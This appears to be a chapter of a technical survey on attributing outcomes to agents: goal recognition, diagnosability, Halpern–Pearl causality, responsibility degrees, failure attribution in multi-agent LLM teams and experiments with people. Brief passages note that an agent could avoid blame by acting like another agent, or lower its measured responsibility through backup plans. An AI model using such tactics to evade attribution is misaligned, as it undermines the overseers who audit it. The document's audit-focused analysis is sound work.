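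Agents can also be hard to tell apart even when they differ all the time. Darwin and Kiefer use two models of sleep, fitted to brain recordings from 51 healthy and 51 diseased people. Their simulations suggest that the evidence grows by about 0.008 per observation. At that rate, reaching 95 percent confidence from even odds takes about 370 observations of 30 seconds each, or about three hours of sleep.

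### The longest stretch without a clue

An average rate suits agents who repeatedly make the same kind of choice, but agents with errands to run often behave identically for a while and then act differently. In the laundry case, the steps A and B share at the machine provide almost no evidence, while the press of the switch is decisive.

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, measure how long such a shared stretch can last. Their *worst-case distinctiveness* is the length of the longest sequence of actions that begins optimal plans for two different goals. Despite the name, a high value is bad for the observer, because an agent following an optimal plan can take that many steps without revealing its goal.

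Their example is an airport hall with one entrance, S, and two gates, labelled L and R here. Passengers take a shortest route, moving one square at a time, either up or sideways.

```
L . . . R
. . . . .
. . . . .
. . . . .
. . S . .
```

Both gates are six steps away. A passenger heading for either one can walk straight up for four steps before having to turn, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. If A always flies from L and B always from R, an observer might watch a blurred figure for up to four steps without learning anything about whether it is A or B.

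The worst case can be much worse than the usual one. Each gate has 15 shortest routes. If a passenger is equally likely to take any of them, only one passenger in 15 walks up all four squares before turning, and the average passenger turns after one and a third squares.

A single barrier directly above the entrance forces every passenger to step left or right at once, which lowers the worst-case distinctiveness to 0 without making either route longer. But this guarantee depends on passengers being efficient. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019), in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, let them waste up to two steps. In the open hall, a passenger can then walk up four squares, step right and step back, and still reach either gate within the limit. This raises the worst-case distinctiveness from 4 to 6, and the single barrier no longer lowers it. Three barriers are needed to bring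 it back to 0.

For household tasks, Jin and colleagues use a simpler measure of overlap. They divide the number of subgoal actions that two tasks share by the number that appear in either, do the same for rooms, and give actions twice the weight of rooms. Scores run from 0 to 1, and their five scenarios range from 0.19 to 0.87, with the laundry case highest. The score is a reasonable guide to difficulty, but it ignores the order of events. In the laundry case, B's task begins at the closet and A's at the bed, so a blurred figure who opens the closet first is probably B. If the camera catches the figure only while loading the machine, it could be either of them.

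The five scenarios also make it hard to separate the effect of similar agents from that of long horizons, because their average horizons rise from 15 to 51.3 steps in the same order as their similarity scores. If a method does worse in the laundry case, the cause may be the similar agents, the long forecast or both.

### Why forecasts get worse with distance

When the observer knows which agent is which but stops watching early, the errors come from the simulation, where each guess starts from where the last one ended. Jin and colleagues report that their vision-only policy predicts an agent's next action with an accuracy of 0.86. Adding a sentence that states the agent's next subgoal, such as "I am going to open the closet in the Bedroom", raises this to 0.92. If each simulated action independently matches the real one with probability $p$, equal to the policy's accuracy, the chance of matching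 $k$ actions in a row is $p^k$.

| Accuracy per action | Copies all 15 steps | Copies all 51 steps | Average step of the first mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 10% | 0.05% | 7.1 |
| 0.92 | 29% | 1.4% | 12.5 |

The two policies differ only slightly on a single action, but over 51 steps the better one is about 30 times as likely to copy the whole sequence. In a batch of 100 rollouts, the weaker policy has less than a 5 percent chance of producing even one exact copy.

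However, exact copying is a much stricter test than the observer needs, because many sequences of actions lead to the machine coming on. In the airport hall, a perfect model of a passenger bound for R would copy any particular route only once in 15 tries, as if it predicted each step with an accuracy of about 0.64, but all of its rollouts would reach R. Similarly, the planner that controls the agents in the simulated households picks at random among equally short paths. Some of the 14 percent of actions that the vision-only policy gets wrong are probably harmless choices of this kind, and more training would not help the policy predict them.

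Other mistakes do more damage than the table implies. A simulated agent that enters the wrong room may face a situation that never appeared in the training records, where its next guess is likely to be worse. *Behaviour cloning*, the standard way to learn a policy from recorded actions, is vulnerable to this problem. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the problem as an inability to recover from a mistake.

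Suppose a policy goes wrong on 1 percent of steps. If it recovers immediately, it spends an average of 0.15 steps off track over a horizon of 15 steps, and 0.51 over a horizon of 51. If it never recovers, it spends about 1.1 and 11 steps off track, so a horizon 3.4 times as long leads to about ten times as much time off track. This is roughly the quadratic growth that *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) describes in its summary of the classical analysis. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, no learning algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case. An ordinary house is milder than the worst case because an agent that takes a wrong turn can usually walk back.

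Attribution depends on how the errors affect the comparison between suspects. If they ruin nine in ten rollouts for both A and B, the ratio of the hit rates stays the same. Hits become rarer, so the wrong suspect is more likely to come out ahead by chance, but more rollouts would fix this.

They would not fix errors that fall more heavily on one suspect. Suppose A is 51 steps from the machine and B is 15, each is equally likely to be heading there, and a simulation reaches the machine only if it copies every step exactly. If the simulation is 92% accurate at each step, B's hit rate would be about 20 times A's, only because A's simulation has more steps to get wrong. The real ratio would be smaller, since inexact copies often reach the machine too, but the error would still favor B as the suspect. A long horizon can therefore make an observer confident in the wrong suspect as well as unsure.

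### When the decisive step leaves no record

Gaps in the record can slow the observer down or remove the evidence completely. If the camera catches one turn in three at random, the pair of agents who turn left 70 and 30 percent of the time take about 26 steps to tell apart instead of 9. In Jin and colleagues' simulator, walking and turning sound alike, so somebody listening from the next room could not tell apart two agents who differ only in how often they turn.

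Control engineers faced this problem with machines. In the early 1990s, Ford engineers wanted to diagnose faults in car exhaust systems while the car was running, and Johnson Controls had similar plans for heating and ventilation. A valve could stick without any sensor detecting it directly, so engineers had to infer the fault from its effects. Sampath and colleagues published the resulting theory in 1995, and *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) recounts how it developed.

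A hidden event is *diagnosable* if an observer can always detect it with certainty within a bounded number of later events. Let $s$ be any history that ends with the hidden event $f$, and let $t$ be any way that things might continue. Then $f$ is diagnosable if there is a number $n$ such that

$$|t| \ge n \;\Rightarrow\; \text{every possible history with the same record as } st \text{ contains } f.$$

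A single pair of histories can violate the condition. If the event occurs in only one of them and their records stay identical however long the observer waits, the record can't establish that the event happened.

To apply this to suspects, let the hidden event be "A switched on the machine". The laundry room has a west door, which only A uses, and an east door, which only B uses. Each evening one of them goes in, switches on the machine and leaves. At first the only sensor is on the machine.

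| What happened | Record from the machine sensor | Record with a west-door sensor added |
|---|---|---|
| A enters, switches on the machine, leaves | machine on | west door, machine on, west door |
| B enters, switches on the machine, leaves | machine on | machine on |

With only the machine sensor, the two records are identical, even after a month of evenings. A better policy model could shift the odds but could not make the event diagnosable. Adding a sensor to the west door lets the observer tell the two histories apart as soon as the machine starts. The east door doesn't need one, because if a working west-door sensor detects nobody, the agent was B.

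Diagnosability also requires a bound on the delay. Suppose the new sensor registers people only as they leave. If A always leaves within five steps of pressing the switch, the answer comes at most five steps late, and the event is still diagnosable. If A might stay in the laundry room indefinitely, no fixed delay is long enough, and the event is not diagnosable.

Engineers can check the condition without listing every history. According to Lafortune and colleagues, two groups independently found a fast method in the early 2000s. It runs two copies of the system model side by side and searches for two histories that produce the same record, only one of which contains the event. The owner of a house or of a team of AI agents could use the same idea before anything goes wrong, by making A the culprit in one copy and B in the other. Any matching pair would show where the records need more detail.

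Certainty is a demanding standard, though. If B used the west door on one evening in fifty, the event would no longer be diagnosable, because a record of the west door could come from either agent. But if A and B were equally likely to be responsible before the record was seen, it would still make A 98 percent likely to be responsible. Most practical questions need only a probability like this, and later versions of the theory add probabilities and limit the chance of a wrong decision.

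Sensor placement can matter more than the number of sensors. In the 2019 version of the airport hall, some squares have no sensor. In the open hall, these gaps raise the worst-case distinctiveness from 4 to 5, because a passenger can walk up four squares and then turn onto one without a sensor. With the barrier in place, the worst-case distinctiveness stays at 1 despite the gaps, and adding a sensor beside the entrance reduces it to 0.

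Security researchers often want to prevent an observer from inferring a secret. They call a system *opaque* when every secret history has a non-secret counterpart with the same record, which is a stronger condition than a lack of diagnosability. An agent that wanted to avoid blame would likewise act only in ways that another agent could equally well have acted.

### What a more complex environment changes

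A larger house has more possible states, more routes between rooms and more ways to produce the same evidence. An open floor three steps long and three steps wide has 20 shortest routes between opposite corners, while one that is ten steps by ten has 184,756. The chance of any particular route becomes tiny, but this alone does not weaken the evidence, because only the ratio between the suspects' probabilities of producing it matters.

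More complex problems do require more computation. Keren and colleagues show that a search for the worst case has to examine at most $b^c$ action sequences, where $b$ is the largest number of choices at any step and $c$ is the cost of the second most costly goal. With three choices per step and 51 steps, that is about 2 × 10²⁴. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) proves that recognising goals with planning software is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, although particular cases may still be easy. Rollouts avoid the exhaustive search but introduce the sampling errors described above.

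Learning the policies gets harder as well. For an agent that always acts the same way in the same state, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that the reward lost by behaviour cloning is at most of the order of

$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\, H^2}{N},$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, $H$ the horizon and $N$ the number of recorded trajectories. Keeping the same guarantee in a house with twice as many states takes twice as many records. Going from 15 steps to 51 takes nearly 12 times as many. The formula concerns lost reward and not mistaken blame, so it is only a rough guide here. But it does suggest why an observer who knows an agent's habits in one small flat may do badly in a large, unfamiliar house, as Jin and colleagues' learned policies did in new rooms.

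More possible actions also mean more possible explanations. Yu, Wen and Liu's *Multi-agent Epistemic Explanatory Diagnosis via Reasoning about Actions* gives the example of an office that only Ann, Bob and Carl can enter. Ann leaves a watch in her drawer and later finds it gone. Bob may have moved it to the desk and then into his own drawer, or he may have taken it out and put it back before Carl took it. The paper proposes preferring explanations that are shorter, involve fewer people or require less effort, which rules out the second explanation. But "Carl took it" is just as short and simple as "Bob took it", so these rules don't favor either suspect. Choosing between them would require evidence about Bob and Carl themselves, or about where the watch is now.

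Extra routes make a house more complex, but they can make it easier to identify who acted if the agents use them at different rates. In a house with a single corridor, a sensor in the corridor provides no evidence about which agent went to the laundry room. A back passage that A takes on 80 percent of trips and B takes on 10 percent would provide some. With even priors, a record of someone in the passage would make A 89 percent likely, and a trip with no such record would make B 82 percent likely. If both agents used the passage equally often, it would add work to the inference without helping to identify the agent.

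*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) bases a method on this difference. A *landmark* is a condition an agent must meet to reach a goal, and the method gives more weight to landmarks that belong to only one candidate goal than to those several goals share. In the laundry case, it would give little weight to a closed machine full of clothes and a lot to a pressed switch.

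Designers can use this to reveal information about agents or to hide it. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) covers changes to an environment that reveal an agent's goal early and changes that keep it private for as long as possible. A corridor that everyone has to share makes it harder for an investigator to tell residents apart, but the residents may prefer it for their privacy.

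## When several agents contributed to the outcome

Exactly one agent pressed the switch in the laundry case, but in a team, several agents may each contribute to an outcome. An observer who has watched every step can still be unsure which of them to call responsible.

Suppose three AI agents are preparing a sales report. A searcher looks up last year's sales and returns 800 when the true figure is 500. A checker, whose job is to catch such errors, approves it. A writer puts the figure into the report and publishes it. The log records all three steps, so we know what each agent did.

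### The but-for test

Lawyers call an action a *but-for* cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The sales report would have been right if the searcher had answered 500, if the checker had rejected 800, or if the writer had left the figure out. All three agents' actions are therefore but-for causes, so this test doesn't identify which agent a developer should repair.

In other cases the test misses an obvious cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) retells a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have hit it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the test even though it broke the bottle. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*. It could happen in the sales team if two searchers could find only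 the same outdated web page. Each could answer 800 or stay silent, and the team would use whichever answer arrived first. If the faster searcher had stayed silent, the team would have used the slower one's answer, and the report would still have been wrong.

In *overdetermination*, several causes operate together and each would have been enough alone. Suppose two searchers work separately on different parts of the report, each supplies a false figure, and one false figure is enough to fail the task. Correcting either figure leaves the other, so neither searcher is a but-for cause. The checker is a but-for cause if it reviewed both figures in one step, because rejecting both would have prevented the failure. The writer is one too, because it could have left both figures out. Under the but-for test, the agents that failed to remove the errors therefore count as causes, but the two that introduced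 them do not.

Whether an agent passes the but-for test can also depend on facts unrelated to its conduct. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, both companies are but-for causes. If it takes 80, only A is, and if it takes 50, neither is.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

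Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl published a more flexible definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern's version of 2015 is simpler. It starts from a causal model, which lists the relevant variables and gives an equation for how each depends on the others. An action, or a set of actions, is an *actual cause* of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The action and the outcome both happened.
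2. The outcome would have disappeared if the action had been different and some chosen set of other facts had stayed as they actually were.
3. No smaller set of actions meets the first two conditions.

In symbols, the middle condition is

$$E_{X = x',\; W = w}(u) = 0.$$

Here $E$ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and $u$ is the *context*, meaning everything the model takes as given. The subscript means that the actions $X$ change to $x'$ while the other facts $W$ keep their actual values $w$. If $W$ is empty, this is the but-for test.

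The definition handles pre-emption well. If we hold fixed the fact that the team did not use the slower searcher's answer and silence the faster searcher, no figure, and so no false figure, reaches the report. The faster searcher is therefore a cause. Silencing the slower searcher does not change the report, whatever else we hold fixed, so the slower searcher is not a cause.

When two figures are false, correcting only one is not enough, whichever facts are held fixed. The searchers' two actions together form a single cause, and each action is *part of a cause*. The 2001 and 2005 versions make each action a separate cause, because they let the observer suppose that other agents had acted differently. This has odd results. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, B's voters are not causes of A's victory. But under the older versions, they become causes if a third candidate is added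 who gets no votes.

The answer also depends on the causal model. If the model has no variable for whose answer the team used, the definition can't distinguish between the two searchers. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, regards this dependence on the model as a strength, because it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model better describes the world. For a team of AI agents, the log has to include which agents gave an answer and whose answer the team used.

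In the original chain of searcher, checker and writer, all three agents are still causes. Halpern suggests narrowing such lists by ignoring imagined situations that are less normal than what really happened. On this view the writer no longer counts as a cause, because leaving out an approved figure would be abnormal for an agent whose job isn't checking. The checker still counts, because catching an error would be normal for it, and so does the searcher.

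### Agents that react to one another

Holding other agents' actions fixed is awkward when those agents would have responded to the change. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study this problem in a *Dec-POMDP*. This is the model from the laundry case extended to several decision-makers, each with its own partial view of the state. To work out what would have happened otherwise, they write every random choice as a fixed rule plus random noise:

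$$A_{i,t} = g(I_{i,t}, U_{i,t}).$$

An equation determines agent $i$'s action $A_{i,t}$ at time $t$ from the noise $U_{i,t}$ and what the agent knows when it chooses, called its *information state* $I_{i,t}$. Similar equations determine the states and observations, and all the noise values together are called the context. An observer who knows the context can change one action, recalculate everything after it with the same noise, and get exactly one alternative history.

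In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the poison had still been there. But if the bodyguard had done that, the assassin would have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard could not have changed the outcome.

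A different assassin has two chances to poison the water and takes each one unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and so does nothing at the second. Preventing the death would require changing what the assassin does both times, so the but-for test wrongly counts the later restraint as part of the cause.

Triantafyllou and colleagues start with a smallest set of changes to the agents' actions that would have altered the outcome. An action in that set is part of the cause only if its agent would have had the same information in the altered history. Otherwise it is a *contingency*, a further change needed to alter the outcome. The poisoning at the first chance is then the whole cause, and the later restraint is a contingency. In the bodyguard's case, only the assassin's action is a cause. In the sales team, changing any one of the three actions is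 enough, so all three remain causes.

### Degrees of responsibility

When several agents' actions count as causes under a definition, an observer may want to know how much each contributed. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the agent's action. In their 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch first, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In the 6–5 election, $N$ is 0 and the degree is 1 for each voter in the majority.

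For agents that act repeatedly, Triantafyllou and colleagues adapt this to a fraction $m/k$, where $k$ counts all the actions in a cause and its contingency, and $m$ counts the agent's own actions in the cause. An agent's degree is the largest value of this fraction across all causes. The degrees need not add up to 1, and here the searcher, checker and writer each get 1. With two searchers and two false figures, each searcher gets 1/2, while the checker and the writer still get 1.

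Under this rule, an agent can lower its degree of responsibility by having a backup plan. The assassin who would have tried again gets a degree of 1/2, because two actions have to change, whereas one with no backup plan gets 1. Likewise, a searcher could halve its responsibility by being ready to repeat its false figure. Triantafyllou and colleagues prevent this by leaving an agent's own contingency actions out of the denominator.

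They also propose averaging over all the causes instead of taking the largest fraction, which gives each agent in the sales team 1/3. Another version counts every alternative action that would have saved the task. If the checker could have rejected the figure or asked for another source, while the searcher and writer had one remedy each, the checker's share rises to 1/2 and the others' shares fall to 1/4 each. An analyst can therefore change the shares by dividing the checker's options more finely.

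The choice of definition also matters in practice. Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid cards for prizes, with two agents against two opponents, and analysed games that the agents failed to win. In at least half of the games with six-card hands, the Halpern–Pearl definition counted two or more of the agents' 12 actions as parts of causes where the new definition would treat them as contingencies. The but-for test did this for three or more actions. Reclassifying these actions changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of 50 percent or more in the most affected games. The comparison shows how much the definitions differ, but not which is right, because it uses the new definition as the standard of correctness.

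### The cost of an exact answer

To find every cause, an observer must test combinations of actions, because it may take several changes to alter the outcome. In a log of 30 steps with three alternatives at each, there are about 2.3 million ways to change up to four actions and about 10¹⁸ ways to change any number. If a combination alters the outcome, the observer must also check that no smaller part of it would have been enough. Halpern proves that deciding whether even one given action is a cause is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

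*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a tree search to reduce the computation. The search builds up combinations one change at a time, skips any that contain a combination already known to work, and concentrates on branches that have produced high degrees of responsibility. For a single game of the card game Euchre with ten-card hands, an exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion simulated steps, while the tree search found the exact degrees within 420,000. That is still a lot if every step is a call to a large language model.

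These figures assume the observer knows the context, but an ordinary log doesn't record the noise behind each choice. Triantafyllou and Radanovic therefore sample many contexts that could have produced the log, calculate each agent's degree of responsibility in each, and average the results. Suppose the sales team's writer sometimes garbles figures, and in three of ten sampled contexts it would have garbled the correct figure too. In those three, correcting the searcher would not have fixed the report but correcting the writer would, so the searcher's degree is 0. In the other seven it is 1, so the average is 0.7.

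With ten samples per game, the tree search came within 0.25 of every agent's true degree in more than 75 percent of runs. More computation often didn't eliminate the remaining error, even when it was enough to solve most of the sampled contexts exactly, because the evidence from each game was consistent with many different contexts.

### Effects that run through other agents

Changing one agent's action may also affect the outcome by changing how other agents respond. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) separate the effect through other agents' responses from the effect through the environment. In their medical simulation, an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician can override it. In one case that ended badly, the clinician accepted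 the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. The researchers estimate that if the clinician had overridden the AI and given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of 0.82.

To split this effect, they first keep the original treatment at step 10 but replace all later actions with those that the clinician and the AI would have taken after the override. This alone raises the chance of success to 0.374. Then they change the treatment at step 10 as well, which adds the rest:

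$$\underbrace{0.820}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{0.374}_{\text{through later actions}} + \underbrace{0.446}_{\text{through the patient's state}}.$$

They divide the part of the effect that runs through later actions between the clinician and the AI using the *Shapley value*, which averages how much each agent adds over every order in which the agents could be included. In their simulations, the simpler method of measuring each agent's effect separately gave results that could differ from the joint effect by up to 95 percent. The split helps in judging blame because a clinician can be expected to foresee how a drug affects a patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI will react. Leaving out the AI's reactions would give the clinician 73.5 percent of the blame for the action.

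In the sales team, the searcher's error reaches the report through the checker and the writer. If a script copied the searcher's figure directly into the report, the error would arrive through the environment, and no later agent could have stopped it.

### Two rules for teams of AI agents

Developers usually want one agent and one step to repair, so researchers who label failed runs need a rule for choosing among several causes. Zhang and colleagues labelled the Who&When logs by choosing the earliest decisive error. In the sales team, that error is the searcher's false figure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* still used this rule in October 2026.

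Chen and colleagues, who labelled the TraceElephant logs, instead blame the agent that missed its assigned chance to recover, which here is the checker. But the formal version in their appendix doesn't mention assigned jobs, and defines the decisive step as the earliest one after which every feasible continuation fails. If the writer could still have noticed the error, failure became inevitable only when the writer published the report, so under this version the writer is to blame.

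| Rule | If the writer can only format text | If the writer could have noticed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | searcher | searcher |
| Last assigned chance to recover | checker | checker |
| Earliest step at which failure is inevitable | checker | writer |

The formal version is hard to apply to language models because they could in principle produce almost any text at any step. If "feasible" includes every recovery, however unlikely, failure becomes inevitable only very late in most runs.

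The rule of the earliest decisive error is ambiguous. After correcting the mistake, Zhang and colleagues also adjust the later steps "to ensure correctness". If this means that nobody makes another mistake, then even a harmless early mistake counts as decisive, because the imagined correction also removes the later error that ruined the task. If it means that later agents respond as they normally would, the rule can miss causes of overdetermined failures. For example, when two searchers each supply a false figure, correcting only one would not save the report, so the earliest decisive error would be the checker's.

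When no single correction would rescue the task, the definition in *DCFA* (2026) selects the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. This requires a graded measure of failure, because correcting only one of the two figures would not improve a pass-or-fail score. *VerifyMAS* (2026) lets a language model name several responsible agents but tells it to exclude any that merely followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless their own actions also contributed. In the sales team, this would probably mean naming the searcher and the checker.

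A developer should choose a rule according to what needs repair. The earliest decisive error shows where bad information entered, and the missed recovery shows where the team's safeguard failed. When an unreliable searcher is paired with a weak checker, counting only missed recoveries would omit the searcher, and counting only the earliest errors would omit the checker.

### Why a complete record can leave the answer open

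All of these definitions rely on what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, but a log records only what did happen. Suppose the searcher gave no source for its figure, and the developer wants to know whether the checker would have caught the error if the searcher had given one. Over many past cases, the checker has missed 60 percent of false figures without a source and 30 percent of those with one. Let $u$, a random number between 0 and 1, represent the checker's luck on this occasion. Both models below fit these miss rates exactly.

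| Model | Misses without a source if | Misses with a source if | Chance that a source would have prevented this miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same luck helps in both cases | $u < 0.6$ | $u < 0.3$ | 50% |
| Luck works in opposite directions | $u < 0.6$ | $u > 0.7$ | 100% |

More logs can't decide between the models, because each review happens either with a source or without one, never both ways with the same random draw. Replaying the review with the source attached would use a new random draw, so many replays would show that the checker catches the error 70 percent of the time when it has a source. They would not show how likely a source was to have prevented this particular miss. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) describes the general problem that different noise distributions and rules can produce the same observed probabilities but different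 counterfactuals.

Researchers add an assumption to get a single answer. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) proposes *counterfactual stability*. Under this assumption, a change could have turned outcome $i$ into outcome $j$ only if it multiplies the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than the probability of $i$. Attaching a source makes catches more likely and misses less likely, so it could not have turned a catch into a miss. The assumption therefore rules out the model in which luck works in opposite directions, which leaves an answer of 50 percent.

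With more than two outcomes, stability may still allow several answers, so the paper uses a specific model that satisfies it:

$$Y = \arg\max_j \,(\ln p_j + G_j).$$

Each outcome's score is the logarithm of its probability $p_j$ plus a random number $G_j$ from a Gumbel distribution, and the outcome with the highest score occurs. To find out what would have happened otherwise, the observer changes the probabilities and keeps the random numbers. According to *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024), other models are stable too, but this one is the only choice if outcomes follow the softmax and arise from adding independent noise to fixed scores. Triantafyllou and colleagues use this model in their card games, but their later work on sepsis assumes noise monotonicity instead. That assumption fits any set of observed probabilities, so such data can't disprove it.

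An observer who doesn't want to rely on an untestable assumption can report a range instead. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that bounds covering every compatible model are often very wide, sometimes from 0 to 1. In the checker's case they run from 50 to 100 percent, so under any model that fits the miss rates, a source would have had at least an even chance of preventing the error.

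## Experiments with people

An ideal observer could simulate thousands of trips to the fridge and count how many fit the evidence. People can't do that consciously, but psychologists have tested whether people reach similar answers and whether they use a similar process.

### Two suspects and a missing snack

For their snack experiment, Wu and colleagues recruited 90 adults, who each judged 20 household scenes. In 13 scenes somebody had taken a snack from the fridge, and in the other seven somebody had watched TV. Participants saw a floor plan showing where the two suspects started, and then received a picture of the house after the event, a recording of the sounds, or both. They answered by moving a slider between "definitely" one suspect and "definitely" the other. Each person judged only one of the three versions of a scene, so 30 people judged each version.

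Each answer was scored from 0 to 100, depending on how close the slider was to the correct end. People averaged about 61 with one kind of evidence and about 8 points more with both. These averages are not percentages of correct answers, since leaving the slider in the middle scores 50. The scoring also rewards overstating confidence. Someone who is 75 percent sure, and right 75 percent of the time, averages 62.5, but would average 75 by always moving the slider all the way to the likelier suspect. Since some of the evidence fitted either suspect, an average of 61 is compatible with fairly good reasoning.

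In the scene with sixteen footsteps each way, the sound shows which suspect did it. The picture alone gave no clue, and people who also heard the footsteps did better than those who only saw it. In another scene, ten footsteps each way would fit both suspects equally well, but the crumbs show which one did it.

People did badly in a scene where the visual and auditory evidence seemed to conflict. Crumbs lay nearer to one suspect, but the recording contained 10 steps to the fridge and 22 steps back. Whoever took the snack had wandered on the way back, so the position of the crumbs was weaker evidence than it looked. Participants who had both the crumbs and the recording did worse than those who had only the recording. Wu and colleagues suggest that crumbs may be easier to use than a count of footsteps, or that the picture made people consider more explanations and left them less sure. Across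 the whole experiment, performance on scenes with both kinds of evidence depended more on how informative the picture was than on how informative the sound was.

The simulation model tended to be more accurate on the scenes that people also judged more accurately. The correlation between its accuracy and theirs was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is none. The correlation was highest for pictures (0.96) and lowest for sounds (0.79), possibly because the model received a written list of the sounds while people had to keep count by ear. The model's accuracy still typically differed from people's by 17 points out of 100, so it predicted which scenes people would find hard better than it predicted their exact scores.

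Wu and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4, which received the scenes as text, and GPT-4V, which received the pictures. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the scores are of historical interest, but they still show that similar averages can hide different patterns of success. GPT-4 averaged about 60 with one kind of evidence and 64 with both, close to the human figures, but it got different scenes right, and its correlation with people across scenes was only 0.37. GPT-4V's correlation was 0.17, and it scored about as well as someone who never moved the slider.

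### From crumbs to a path

People's judgments might match a simulation model even if people don't simulate anything and just choose the option nearest to the crumbs. To test this, Lopez-Brau and colleagues asked 40 adults to rate, for each of 23 rooms, how likely the walker was to have used each door and headed for each of three corners. The researchers placed the crumbs so that neither the nearest corner nor a straight line from the door reliably gave the answer.

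People's ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the simulation model's, even though the researchers had fixed that model's settings before collecting any data. A statistical model trained on people's own answers, using only the number of doors and the distances from the crumbs to the doors and corners, reached 0.49. People's ratings were also uncertain in the same rooms as the simulation model's. These figures measure agreement with an ideal observer, not how often people named the true door or corner.

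Another 40 people drew the path they thought the walker had taken. Each person drew one path per room, and the combined drawings showed how people's guesses were spread. The share of paths that began at each door and the share that ended at each corner correlated at 0.89 with the first group's ratings. The drawings would not have shown this spread if everybody had drawn the most probable path. Lopez-Brau and colleagues conclude that people sample from the paths they consider possible, choosing likelier ones more often. The drawn paths were somewhat less efficient than the model's.

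In the laundry case, the observer also knows the suspects' habits. Another experiment, with 160 people, added this kind of information by marking which door or corner the walker had chosen on nine earlier visits. People's judgments had a correlation of 0.91 with the model's, so people can combine a record of habits with a physical trace roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

Judging how many people had been in a room was harder. With two piles of crumbs and a choice between one walker and two, the correlation fell to 0.76, and with only 15 rooms the true figure could plausibly be from 0.43 to 0.91. People's answers differed most from the model's in rooms where the best answer was "probably one" or "probably two". These rooms require weighing many single paths against many pairs of paths, which is hard to do in one's head.

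The instructions made all these tasks easier than a real puzzle. Participants knew that somebody had been in the room, and in the single-pile task they also knew that the walker had gone directly to one of the three corners.

### Noticing a trace, and what children make of it

Outside the laboratory, an observer first has to notice that somebody was there. According to the review by Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, people begin to associate order with an agent in infancy. Adults stop making this inference, or reverse it, when a natural force such as gravity could have produced the order. Mistakes are also a clue to an agent, and people searching a display find block towers with small, humanlike errors faster than perfectly aligned ones.

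Children can also infer a person's state of mind from a trace. In *The Signature of All Things* (2020), Pelz, Schulz and Jara-Ettinger showed 35 children aged four to six pairs of dressers with different drawers left open. The children could match the dressers to what somebody had been thinking. Many open drawers, for example, suggest that the person didn't know where to look.

A missing trace can also be informative. *What happened here?* (Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger, 2021) studied whether children use their understanding of physics to infer actions from a conspicuous lack of evidence. Lifting an upside-down cup full of rice will probably leave grains on the table, but a cup holding a few large rocks can be lifted and replaced without leaving anything. A clean table is therefore good evidence that nobody touched the rice, but poor evidence about the rocks. Children appreciate this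 difference, and an observer needs to understand it before treating a lack of crumbs as evidence that someone did not act.

In *Who Peeked?*, children used the proportions of gumballs and the order in which people picked them to infer whether somebody knew which ones they were picking. If one gumball in ten is red, someone picking at random will draw three red ones in a row only about once in a thousand tries, so peeking is a much better explanation. The paper includes the caveat that children may have been able to solve the task without thinking about knowledge itself.

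Children and adults use similar reasoning to detect copying. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner explain that two identical designs are stronger evidence of copying when the design is inefficient. Two people working separately could easily arrive at the same efficient design, just as two efficient walkers will often take the same corridor, but an inefficient design is less likely to be shared by coincidence.

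These abilities may require more than social intelligence. Lopez-Brau and colleagues describe vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for different predators but fail to infer from a python's tracks that a python is nearby, even after seeing a python make such tracks. Perhaps reading a trace requires combining knowledge about behaviour with knowledge about physical effects.

Combining sight and sound seems to take longer to develop. Outa, Zhou and colleagues, in *Stop, children what's that sound?* (2022), asked children aged three to eight to work out which of three holes a ball had fallen from inside a covered box. Wu and colleagues cite this as one of several studies in which young children struggled with such problems.

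### The most promising explanation first

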